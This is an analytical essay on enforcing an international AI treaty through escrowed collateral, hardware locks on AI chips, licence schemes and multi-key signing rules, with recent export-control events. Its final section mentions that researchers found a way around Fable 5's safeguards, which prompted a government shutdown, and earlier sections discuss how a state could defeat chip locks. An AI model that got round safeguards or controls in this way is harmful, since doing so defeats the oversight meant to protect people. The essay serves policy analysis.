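Holders rarely executed medieval hostages, even though parties often broke the agreements the hostages guaranteed. Adam Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012) describes these hostages as people whom one party gave to guarantee a treaty, a wartime commitment or a debt. Strange History's *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (2012), a blog post that cites Kosto, gives about thirty killings in 1,500 cases, or 2 per cent. The rate among broken agreements must have been higher, since a holder had no reason to kill when the agreement was kept. If a quarter of the agreements had been broken, for example, and every killing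 had followed a breach, the rate would have been 8 per cent.

Hostages faced other harms besides death. The historian Weikert writes that holders starved and mutilated them, and that some disappeared. A father who broke his word might therefore have suffered greatly even if his son lived.

In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman describes a hostage arrangement that failed on both sides. King Stephen of England held young William Marshal as security for a promise by the boy's father. The father broke the promise and was willing to let his son die, but Stephen would not kill the boy.

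Stephen's difficulty is a general one. A reader's note on Williamson's 1983 article dismisses its whole argument on the grounds that a holder will "execute" a hostage only if doing so benefits the holder at the time. If A's collateral is worthless to B, B has no reason to invent a breach, but it also has little reason to carry out the forfeiture after a real one, especially if A offers it something to drop the matter. If the collateral is valuable to B, B has a reason to carry out the forfeiture, but also a reason to invent a breach. A custodian who neither gains from the forfeiture nor has any choice about it would avoid both problems.

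### The Algiers Accords

Iran and the United States used custodians in 1981 to end the crisis over 52 Americans detained in Iran. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the main text of the Algiers Accords, describes Algeria's role as intermediary. Neither side wanted to go first, so they agreed to choose a central bank acceptable to both, which would hold Iranian assets on Algeria's instructions. The Bank of England took the role and released the money once Algeria had certified that the Americans were out of Iran. A 1986 award by the Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal records that $3.667 billion of it went to the Federal Reserve Bank, which used it to repay Iran's loans from groups of banks.

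A second account protected Americans who had claims against Iran. As further assets were returned, Iran received half, and Algeria's central bank put the other half into this security account until the balance reached $1 billion. If the balance later fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly. The account was at a Dutch bank, in the name of Algeria's central bank. Its only purpose, according to the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad* (1981), was to secure and pay the awards of a tribunal that the United States and Iran had set up.

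Iran refilled the account several times, then stopped in November 1992. In 1996 it agreed to deposit part of a settlement from the United States, but it had not otherwise resumed refilling the account by November 1999, when the Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal held a hearing on the dispute. The United States asked the tribunal to order Iran to restore the $500 million minimum. Iran answered that the existing balance would cover any future awards.

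The accords protected the deposited money from Iran but relied on Iran's goodwill for future deposits. A treaty on AI should therefore require the full deposit before it takes effect. The right amount is hard to set in advance, because a breach may become more valuable to A as its technology improves, and a deposit that was sufficient at signing may be too small five years later.

### What escrow between great powers requires

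A and B would need four things:

- a stake large enough to deter a breach
- a custodian that neither side controls
- a test for releasing the collateral that both accept
- a way of carrying out the forfeiture that the depositor can't stop

The Algiers Accords met these conditions for their own limited purpose. The security account only had to cover commercial and private claims, which is far easier than deterring a state that hopes for lasting dominance. The United States and Iran could also find outsiders willing to act, but if A and B are the two leading AI powers, almost every possible host for the custodian will depend on one of them for trade or defence.

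A custodian may also accept an offer to release a party from its commitment. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The bet would commit him to that limit, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling suggests that institutions could specialize in holding such commitments and depend for their business on a reputation for never renegotiating.

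### What an AI custodian would change

With an AI custodian, A and B could examine the release test before signing. Experts from both sides could run the AI on thousands of invented cases, including borderline ones such as a training run split between two companies, and see when it would order a forfeiture. They can't test human arbitrators this way. But good results would not prove that the AI would rule the same way in a real case, or that its sensor data would be accurate.

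The AI could also carry out a forfeiture within seconds, without waiting for officials whom A could bribe or threaten. A would have to corrupt the AI's software or hardware instead. Aarne and Petrie describe how two hostile blocs could build a device that neither would have to trust completely. Each bloc supplies one of two processors that perform the same calculations, and the device locks if their outputs differ. One bloc's protective enclosure could sit inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security chips would often be too weak for this, and that hidden flaws are especially hard to find in physical defences.

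The locking rule creates a problem for escrow that Aarne and Petrie don't discuss. If the collateral stays where it is when the processors disagree, A can keep it by making its own processor reject every finding of a breach. If the collateral is forfeited when they disagree, B can take it by making its processor accept a false finding. A third processor could break the tie, but A and B would need to find a country they both trusted to make it, which is much the same problem as finding a neutral bank.

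An AI does not make the stake larger. The party posting it must still own something valuable enough and be willing to give up control of it.

### What A could pledge today

| Collateral | Does a breach destroy its value to A? | Would B be tempted to claim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves | Yes, unless A can create the same currency | Yes, if B receives the money or issued the bonds |
| Gold | Yes, once it leaves A's control | Yes, unless it goes to somebody else |
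| Data centres on B's territory | Yes, unless A has enough chips elsewhere | Strongly, because B could use the chips |
| Encrypted model weights | Only A's exclusive use of them | Strongly, if A's model is better than B's |

The United States can create dollars, so a dollar deposit would cost it less than it would cost China. China could pledge part of its large foreign reserves, but if it pledged American government bonds and the custodian cancelled them after a forfeiture, the United States would gain because it would owe that much less. The custodian could instead sell the bonds and give the proceeds to a group of poor countries, which would remove most of the United States' temptation to seek a forfeiture. Those countries would then have an interest in the verdict, so they should have no part in reaching it.

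Gold suits both governments better than dollars as collateral because neither can print it. But an AI can't move gold itself. People have to guard it and hand it over, and the state where the vault is located can order them not to release it.

A data centre owned by A on B's territory would be a more relevant pledge. If A lost a large share of its chips for breaching the treaty, the loss would punish A and make it less likely to win the race. However, B would control the building and could study or seize the hardware. If each bloc hosted an equal number of the other's chips, a breach would swap them and leave neither bloc with fewer.

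The blocs could place the chips in a third country and have the enforcer disable them after a breach. B would still benefit from losing A's chips as a rival resource, because A would be less likely to win the race. Suppose B gets A's chips disabled on a false charge, which raises B's chance of winning the open race from 50 to 60 per cent. In the main example, the race is then worth 1.08 to B, compared with 1 for keeping the treaty. Collateral that matters for the race can thus tempt B to make a false charge even if B never receives the collateral, whereas gold that goes to poor countries would have little effect on who wins.

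A trained AI system consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the system. A could deposit an encrypted copy of its best model, and the custodian would give B the key if A broke the treaty. A would still have the model but would lose its lead. In the main example, this would deter A if it cut A's chance of winning from 75 per cent to below about 56 per cent.

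The deposit would contain A's last declared model but not the secretly trained one that gives A its new advantage. A might also deposit a weaker model, so experts from both blocs would have to test the file in a secure facility before the custodian sealed it. The pledge binds only a bloc that is ahead, because the laggard's weights are of little use to the leader. B could also gain its rival's best system by making a successful false accusation. The custodian could never undo that release, because B could copy the weights within hours.

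### What a smart contract can bind

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many computers, and transfers assets recorded there when certain conditions are met. It looks like an ideal custodian because A can't stop the transfer by pressuring one bank or government.

But the program can only change entries in its own ledger. If A deposits a token that represents ten tonnes of gold in a Swiss vault, the program can assign the token to somebody else, but the new holder gets the gold only if the vault's owner honours the token. The same is true of bonds at Euroclear and chips in a data centre. A central bank's digital currency does exist on a ledger, but the bank runs that ledger and can usually freeze or reissue the money. A cryptocurrency without an issuer avoids this problem, but a state would have to buy an enormous amount of it, and the price might collapse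 before the treaty ended.

A public ledger is also a poor place for the key to A's model weights, because anyone can read what is stored on it. The parties would have to keep the key elsewhere and trust whoever kept it. The contract cannot detect a breach at A's data centres, so someone must report it, and whoever does so decides what happens to the collateral.

### Extortion and writing off the stake

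B could exploit A's collateral without claiming it. B might threaten to file a complaint unless A gave way in a trade dispute, and A might give way to avoid the risk of a wrong verdict. Schelling finds a similar problem in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. A woman pleads with a judge for her brother's life and so reveals how much she would give up for him. The judge had no reason to torture the brother before, but now he demands that she sleep with him and threatens to torture her brother if she refuses. A state that deposits its most valued possessions as collateral gives its rival the same kind of information.

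The treaty could discourage baseless complaints by making B forfeit part of its own deposit for filing one. The penalty would have to be small, or B would hesitate to report a real breach when its evidence was incomplete.

A state that expects to win outright may count its collateral as a cost of winning, or plan to take it back afterwards. Schelling's general advice on threats suggests a partial solution. He wrote that a man who might kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. The enforcer could likewise take part of the state's deposit for each refused inspection or missing shipment of chips, while the state was still far from victory.

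But each slice leaves A with less to lose. If A deposits 0.8 and loses 0.1 for each step, only 0.3 remains after five steps. That is less than the 0.35 A gains from a full breach in the main example, so the deposit would no longer deter A unless A agreed to refill it.

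## How an AI chip can be made to refuse work

If A's chips stop running after a breach, A suffers a loss without having deposited anything, and the forbidden run may stop too. The lock would be a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into an AI chip or its enclosure that reports on or restricts the chip's use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI computation through hardware and concludes that those a treaty would need most are the least mature.

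### What the lock consists of

The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret number, called a private key, and keeps a matching public key on record. The chip can sign a message with the private key. Anyone who has the public key can then check that the message came from that chip and that nobody altered it. This works only while the private key stays inside the chip, because anyone who copied it could forge the chip's signature.

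With such a key, the chip can produce a signed statement about its own state, called an attestation. The enforcer sends a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital fingerprint of its firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware. Because the number is new each time, A can't send back an old answer. If A has changed the firmware, the fingerprint no longer matches. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that some devices run only firmware signed by the manufacturer and reject outdated versions, so A couldn't go back to one with a known flaw.

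Attestation can show the enforcer that the lock is in place, but stopping work requires a second processor that can halt the AI chip, which Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor. One of their more secure designs puts it on the path data takes into and out of the AI chip, so it can check the work without relying on that chip's own measurements. They think an outside company might be able to do this by modifying the part that connects each chip to the network.

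Any rule with a date in it also needs a clock that A can't set back. Otherwise A could extend a permission that ends on 1 April by keeping the clock at 31 March. The chip could instead count work rather than time. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, each chip has a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. About 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip would enforce the allowance. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most half a per cent to the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

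All these parts would be in A's building, so they need a tamper-resistant enclosure. If the enforcer only reports breaches, it is enough that A can't open many enclosures without leaving traces. But traces won't deter a government that has decided to break the treaty openly. Petrie and Aarne therefore argue that a lock on future use needs an enclosure that detects tampering and permanently disables the chip before anyone can bypass the rules or extract the key.

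### Measuring where a chip is

The simplest use of attestation is a location check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known site sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with its signed identity. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Slow equipment and indirect cables make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has extracted the key and is answering from somewhere else.

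This precision is enough for export control, which requires distinguishing Malaysia from mainland China. Enforcing a treaty would require more precision, because A's chips are supposed to be in A. The enforcer would need to know whether a chip had moved from a declared data centre to a secret one, perhaps 50 kilometres away. A signal makes that round trip in half a millisecond, and one extra millisecond of network delay would widen the search area by 100 kilometres in every direction. The enforcer would therefore need a server close to each data centre, on land that A controls.

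A failed location check also has no effect on the chip by itself. It could trigger an inspection, or regulators could combine it with a stronger measure. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips found in restricted places.

### Stopping a chip by order or by silence

The enforcer disables a chip remotely by sending a signed order. The guarantee processor checks the signature and halts the chip. The whole process could take seconds if A hasn't cut the network.

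An operating licence is slower but works even after A has cut the network, because a chip stops by itself if its licence isn't renewed. Code locks on nuclear weapons work similarly, keeping the weapon unusable until somebody supplies the code. A ruleset specifies which computations a chip will perform, and doesn't depend on messages once installed.

| Mechanism | What the enforcer does after a breach | If A has cut the network | Main risk to a state that complied |
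|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Looks for chips that have moved | It loses track of the chips, which keep running | Suspicion after a network fault |
| Remote disabling | Sends a stop order | The chips keep running | Sudden shutdown by mistake or by an intruder |
| Operating licence | Withholds the next renewal | The chips run until the licence expires | Shutdown after a long outage |
| Ruleset | Nothing, as the rules are already on the chip | The chips still block the forbidden run | Blocked work that only resembles a forbidden run |

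The enforcer could combine stop orders with licences. A stop order works at once if A leaves the network connected, and the licence limits how long A can continue after disconnecting it.

### A 90-day licence in A's data centres

Suppose A's 100,000 declared chips each receive a 90-day licence on 1 January. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, an expiry date and the signature of whoever holds the signing keys. The guarantee processor checks the signature, compares the expiry date with its clock and lets the chip run until 1 April.

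On 15 January A cuts the network and starts its forbidden run. The enforcer confirms the breach on 1 February, but its stop order can't reach the disconnected chips. It also refuses to renew the chips' licences, which expire on 1 April. The run needs 70 million chip-hours, or about 29 days on A's 100,000 chips, so A finishes on 13 February, almost seven weeks before the licences expire. By the time all the chips stop, A has copied the finished model elsewhere.

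A licence this long punishes A but doesn't make the breach fail. The punishment is severe because A loses its whole declared fleet within three months. In Gan's model, the time left to respond is still 5.7 months after two years of a pause, so A could lose the fleet before it has turned its new AI model into a lasting advantage. But A could run the AI model on any unlocked chips it had hidden.

To stop the run itself, the licence has to be shorter than the run. If the run needs R chip-hours and A has N chips, the licence must last fewer than

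R ÷ (24 × N) days.

For this run, the limit is 292 days if A has 10,000 chips, 29 days if it has 100,000, and less than three days if it has a million. Faster chips would shorten the limit. A 90-day licence would be short enough only if A had fewer than about 32,000 chips, so the treaty would have to shorten the licences as A's data centres grew.

Staggered expiry dates don't stop A from completing the run. If its licences run out evenly over the 90 days, A loses about 1,100 chips a day after it cuts the network and finishes in about 37 days.

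A licence that counts work works better. If each chip could hold an allowance of at most 100 hours of full use, the whole fleet could do no more than 10 million chip-hours without a renewal, however long A keeps the network down. That is a seventh of what the run needs. A chip that trains models around the clock would need a new allowance about every four days. A lightly used hospital chip could last for weeks, and an idle chip would use none of its allowance during an outage.

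### Rules that block a run above the cap

A ruleset would block only the forbidden work, so it could spare the hospitals altogether. Ansari mentions a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for chips that halt after a fixed number of operations. The difficulty is that each chip performs only a tiny fraction of a large training run.

Suppose the treaty caps training at 5 × 10²⁵ operations and A's run needs 10²⁶. If each of the 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, its own counter will reach only about 10²¹ in 29 days, which is 1/50,000 of the cap. The guarantee processors therefore have to exchange and add up their counts, and A must not be able to connect chips to the run without including them in the total. Petrie and Aarne require the processors to encrypt and authenticate their messages to one another, partly so that they can apply rules to work spread over many chips.

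A could also train a model to just below the cap, stop, and later start a new run from it. To catch this, the count would have to stay attached to the model as a signed record that the chips check before continuing the training.

The rules must distinguish training from other uses of AI chips. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But the operators of those computers were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people who disguise their work. If the rules also wrongly blocked 5 per cent of permitted jobs, a data centre running 1,000 permitted jobs a day would have 50 stoppages, and its operators would soon ask for a way to override the rules.

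### How long it would take to build

Ansari grades each mechanism as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Rulesets and work-based licences both depend on counting operations inside the chip, which Ansari grades as in need of research and development, meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

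Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the full mechanism, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne instead allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to make the older ones useless for the most advanced AI work. That totals 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started at the end of 2026 would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale use by 2027.

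These figures are rough guesses. Ansari relied on published literature, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The upper figure depends on the world's stock of computing power continuing to grow fast. If growth slows, older chips will stay useful for longer, and the figure could be too low.

Methods that are faster to deploy give weaker protection. A company could attach guarantee processors to chips already in use, but these may be easier to detach. A firmware update would be faster still. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write one that makes existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, though they warn that it would not fully resist physical attack.

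### When the violator owns the building

A's government would have laboratories, skilled engineers and as much time as it liked with chips in its own buildings, whereas a commercial smuggler has limited money and has to avoid the police. A flaw in the firmware would be the most damaging, because A could use it to unlock every chip at once, while a physical attack has to succeed on each chip separately.

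Suppose it takes one technician a day to open an enclosure, and half the attempts destroy the chip. With 500 technicians, A would gain 250 usable chips a day. If it put each one to work immediately, it would complete the 70 million chip-hours in about 153 days instead of 29. So although A could defeat the lock, other states would have about five months to respond instead of one. The delay would disappear if A secretly opened the enclosures before the breach, so inspectors would still have to check them regularly.

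Ansari argues that the right standard against states is evidence of tampering, as with the IAEA's seals, because absolute protection is unrealistic. That standard is reasonable for a treaty that relies on governments to act on the evidence, but too weak for an enforcer that relies on the lock itself. The IAEA knew that North Korea had cut its seals, but North Korea still went on to test a bomb.

### Chips that have no lock

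A needs to hide only a fraction of its chips from the licence system. With 20,000 unlocked chips, it could finish the run in 146 days, about as fast as it could by breaking open the enclosures. The unlocked chips might be older ones that it never declared, or ones from its own factories.

Domestic production is the harder problem. Ansari points out that hardware controls are feasible because few firms can make advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the lock. American lawmakers have the same concern. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, a version of the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, would have the Commerce Department assess every year how well foreign AI chips compete with American ones.

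Export bans also leave fewer foreign chips for a lock to control. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to ship to China, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Another bill would block sales of the next generation for at least 18 months. Such bans may slow China's AI developers now, but as more of their computing power comes from Chinese-made chips, an American company could stop less of their work by withholding licences. A treaty would then have to put the lock in Chinese chips too, which would require the Chinese government's consent.

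### What governments and Nvidia have done so far

The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, concerns only the location of chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods the bill would accept: inspections, statements by companies, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the law would not let anyone disable a chip that ended up in the wrong place. A text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would let officials require a report when the system can't confirm that a chip has stayed where it should. If a chip stopped sending signals, officials may therefore require a report under this bill, whereas a licence scheme would shut the chip down.

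The drafters deliberately avoided stronger measures. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft bill forbids features that could disable a chip without due process and postpones any slowing of chips until a study is done. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the bill, says officials would also have to consider whether a kill switch is needed.

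The bill is close to becoming law. By November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version. Congress had not yet passed that version, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

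Chip companies had resisted the tracking rules. In March 2026 their trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account, according to Newsroom America.

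On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI must run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks which chips they have and where the chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery, and that the tool, introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about the size of A's fleet in the example. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

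Foster wants to go further, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up at all. His talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025) also proposed time-limited licences and international cooperation on licensing. His bill would come closer to the lock that a treaty needs than anything now before Congress, but it would be an American law for enforcing American export rules.

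China has already objected to the possibility of such a lock. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator had questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip. The regulator claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. It didn't name the experts, and Nvidia denied the claim. Days later, a White House official confirmed that the US government was exploring changes to chips for better location tracking, but he didn't mention remote shutdown (Taipei Times, 2025).

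Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," arguing that hackers could use them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Part of this argument doesn't apply to a treaty, since both blocs would know about the lock, and Petrie and Aarne propose an open design that experts from any country could examine. Hackers would still be a danger, because anyone who stole the keys for remote disabling could stop A's chips in seconds. If the chips depended on licences, an attacker could eventually stop them without the keys by knocking out the servers that issue renewals.

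## Who holds the keys to the chips

Whoever signs the licences for A's chips decides whether they run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that six include a kill switch, a chip licence or both. It assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside objections about sovereignty. Those objections depend largely on who must sign, because an engineer can build the same chip to accept a licence from one government, from any of several, or only from all of them.

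### One lock under three signing rules

Suppose a third bloc, C, joins the treaty, and A, B and C each hold one key. Under k-of-n signing, a chip accepts a message only if at least k of the n key holders have signed it, so blocking a message takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few, since under a two-of-three rule one bloc's refusal doesn't stop the other two.

Requiring more signatures to pass a new rule protects the chips' users, because a new rule usually takes something away from them, but requiring more signatures to issue a licence puts them at greater risk, because they need the licence to carry on working.

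| Signatures needed | Who can impose a new restriction | Who can stop A's chips by refusing a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | Only all three blocs together | B alone, or C alone |
| Two of three | Any two blocs, against the third | B and C together |
| One of three | Any bloc, against the other two | Nobody, unless A refuses too |

If a licence needs a signature from only one of the three blocs, bloc A can always sign for its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest this rule as a protection against abuse, since the major states could disable a device only if they all agreed. The rule would work against a smuggler or a company that all three blocs distrusted, but a treaty-enforcing AI could not use it to punish A.

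Aarne and Petrie take unanimity as the starting point for new rules. A two-of-three rule would let B and C slow down a type of chip that only A uses, or pressure A into sharing its technology. Major states would probably insist on a veto to prevent this, although a state that didn't know whether it would end up in the minority might accept majority voting. But under unanimity, the bloc least worried about AI limits how strict the rules can be, and negotiations take longer with every added key holder. Smaller states could share one key.

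### What happens when the rules expire

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each version of the rules expires after a limited time, such as three months. A chip stops working if its owner hasn't installed the next version by then. Without a deadline, A could keep the old, looser rules on its chips after B had switched to the new ones. Deadlines also force owners to install bug fixes, so the first versions might last only a month, while engineers are still finding bugs.

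The deadline gives every bloc with a veto a way to threaten the others. Suppose the current rules expire on 1 April and blocs A, B and C must all sign their replacement. C can refuse to sign until A and B give it a trade concession. If they haven't agreed by 1 April, every chip in all three blocs will stop, but C may not mind much if it has few chips.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of blocs extend the rules already on the chips. If two signatures are enough for an extension, A and B can keep all the chips running while they negotiate with C. Two blocs could still stop all the chips if both refused to sign.

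Letting a single bloc extend the rules would remove that danger but make cheating easier. B could agree to a stricter cap on training, then secretly sign an extension of the old version and use it in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. Inspectors could require each chip to report its version, but B might claim that the chips it was hiding had been lost in transit. Another remedy is to keep every bloc's signing key inside a locked device that numbers each signature, so that nobody can approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that device to further research.

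An expiry would do less harm if chips fell back on simpler, permanent rules instead of stopping. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the same series as Aarne and Petrie's, calls these a baseline ruleset. The rules would always permit any computation on a small enough group of chips with slow enough connections to other computers. They could also permit larger workloads that the authorities had previously approved, such as running a model they had found to be safe. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model while a large training run on the same kind of chip stopped.

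With this fallback, C's refusal would delay A's research but spare most of A's economy. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, and think it would make states more willing to give up a veto over new rules. But they doubt a major state would accept losing frontier research indefinitely, and they expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the lock. The chips would have to reliably measure the size of their own group, or A could join many small groups into a large one.

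### If one bloc secretly frees its chips

In the worst case, a bloc removes the lock from its own chips and then uses its signature against everyone else's. Suppose three blocs have a million chips each, and bloc A finds a flaw that lets it unlock all of its own. The signing rules determine what happens to the other two million.

| Signatures needed to renew | Signatures needed to loosen the rules | B's and C's position after A refuses to sign |
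|---|---|---|
| Three | Three | All their chips stop when the rules expire |
| Two | Three | Their chips run, but only under the old cap |
| Two | Two | Their chips run, and they can lift the cap |

In the first row, A goes from owning a third of the working chips to owning all of them. If this made A certain to win any race that avoided catastrophe, its breach would be worth 1.8 on the scale used earlier, up from 1.35 in the main example.

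Letting two blocs extend the rules prevents the shutdown but still leaves B and C at a disadvantage. An extension keeps the old cap in place, and A can veto any version that removes it. B and C would go on obeying a treaty that no longer restrained A until they found a way to break their own locks. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make a treaty based on locked rules unacceptable to important states. They consider a treaty based only on verification more stable in most cases, because B could abandon its limits as soon as it caught A breaking the rules.

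A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring three signatures to tighten the rules but only two to remove them. It might be hard for a chip to check whether one complicated set of rules is looser than another, so the blocs could agree in advance on a single message that lifts all limits. Any two blocs could then end the restrictions for everyone, perhaps on a false claim that the third had cheated. The other two blocs would still need to learn of A's breach quickly, since A would gain a lead for as long as the breach stayed hidden.

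### When the AI is a clerk and when it is a judge

The blocs write a fixed ruleset beforehand, and it applies to all chips alike. An AI that held a key under this system would only check that a new version carried the required approvals, add its own signature and send the file out. It would not need to decide whether A had cheated.

A discretionary licence can single out particular chips. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), each licence names one chip and works only once. An AI that signed the licences could renew them for 99,000 of A's chips and refuse the other thousand. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing licences for missing chips, so that A could prove that nobody could use the chips it had really lost.

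To use this power well, the AI would have to judge from the evidence whether A had hidden the missing chips, whether an unexplained power reading justified a refusal, and how many chips to stop. The blocs could return the AI to a clerical role by setting a fixed test for renewing licences. For example, they could require it to renew every licence unless a council had signed a finding against the owner, which would leave the judgement to the council.

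The AI could also have a casting vote. Suppose it replaces C as the third key holder, and each licence for A's chips needs two signatures from among A, B and the AI. A will sign for its own chips, so if B accuses A of cheating and refuses to sign, the AI decides whether to grant the licence. The AI couldn't stop the chips by itself, as it could if it held the only key, because A and B can license them without it. But B could shut down A's chips by corrupting only the AI.

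The number of signatures required also affects the risks from lost or stolen keys. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, and that a thief who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. A thief needs only one key to unlock every chip if any of the three blocs can sign alone, but needs three if all must sign. Requiring all three signatures also means that the permanent loss of one bloc's key would stop every chip.

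Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. His main design builds the public keys into the circuit. This makes them harder to alter, but the blocs could not remove a key held by a thief, or by a government they no longer trusted, from chips already in use.

### A veto over each other's chips

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's computing. Each bloc's chips would need signatures from both blocs, much as some missiles have needed two countries' keys. This would not require a separate enforcer. Aarne and Petrie don't expect the blocs to use this veto often. It would be meant to give the bloc that was behind a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A narrower veto could cover only training runs that advance the frontier or large new deployments of existing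 models, but it would be harder to build.

If B refuses to renew A's licences, A will probably refuse to renew B's, so the threat gives more leverage to the bloc that would suffer less. Suppose A would lose 0.4 from a month without AI chips and B only 0.1, because A's economy uses AI more. To avoid the stoppage, A should accept any demand under which it loses less than 0.4, while B would reject any under which it loses more than 0.1. The veto therefore helps a lagging bloc that depends little on AI, but it gives the leading bloc a reason to stay out of the treaty or build chips without the lock.

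Stored licences could give one side an advantage. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* recommends letting a chip hold several licences, so that its work isn't interrupted unnecessarily. B could collect three months of A's signatures and then stop signing for A. A's chips would run out of licences first, and B would have months to make demands. Both blocs would need the same limit on how much authorised work a chip could hold in reserve.

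### The American shutdown of June 2026

A single government can already cut off access to some AI models. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both, including the company's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

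The order came as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

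Neither ground clearly covered this case. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model's technology, since users never see the weights or code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

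The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The department did not need to convince another government, or even Anthropic, before the shutdown took effect. If a licence from any one of three governments had been enough for access, Washington's refusal alone would not have ended it.

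The government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with an extra filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing.

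Shutting off a hosted model like Fable 5 is much easier than shutting off a chip abroad. The model runs on servers that the company controls, so the company can cut off foreign customers by rejecting their requests. It needs no lock in the customers' hardware, and they have no copy of the model to unlock. A's chips are in A's buildings, where its engineers can attack the lock.

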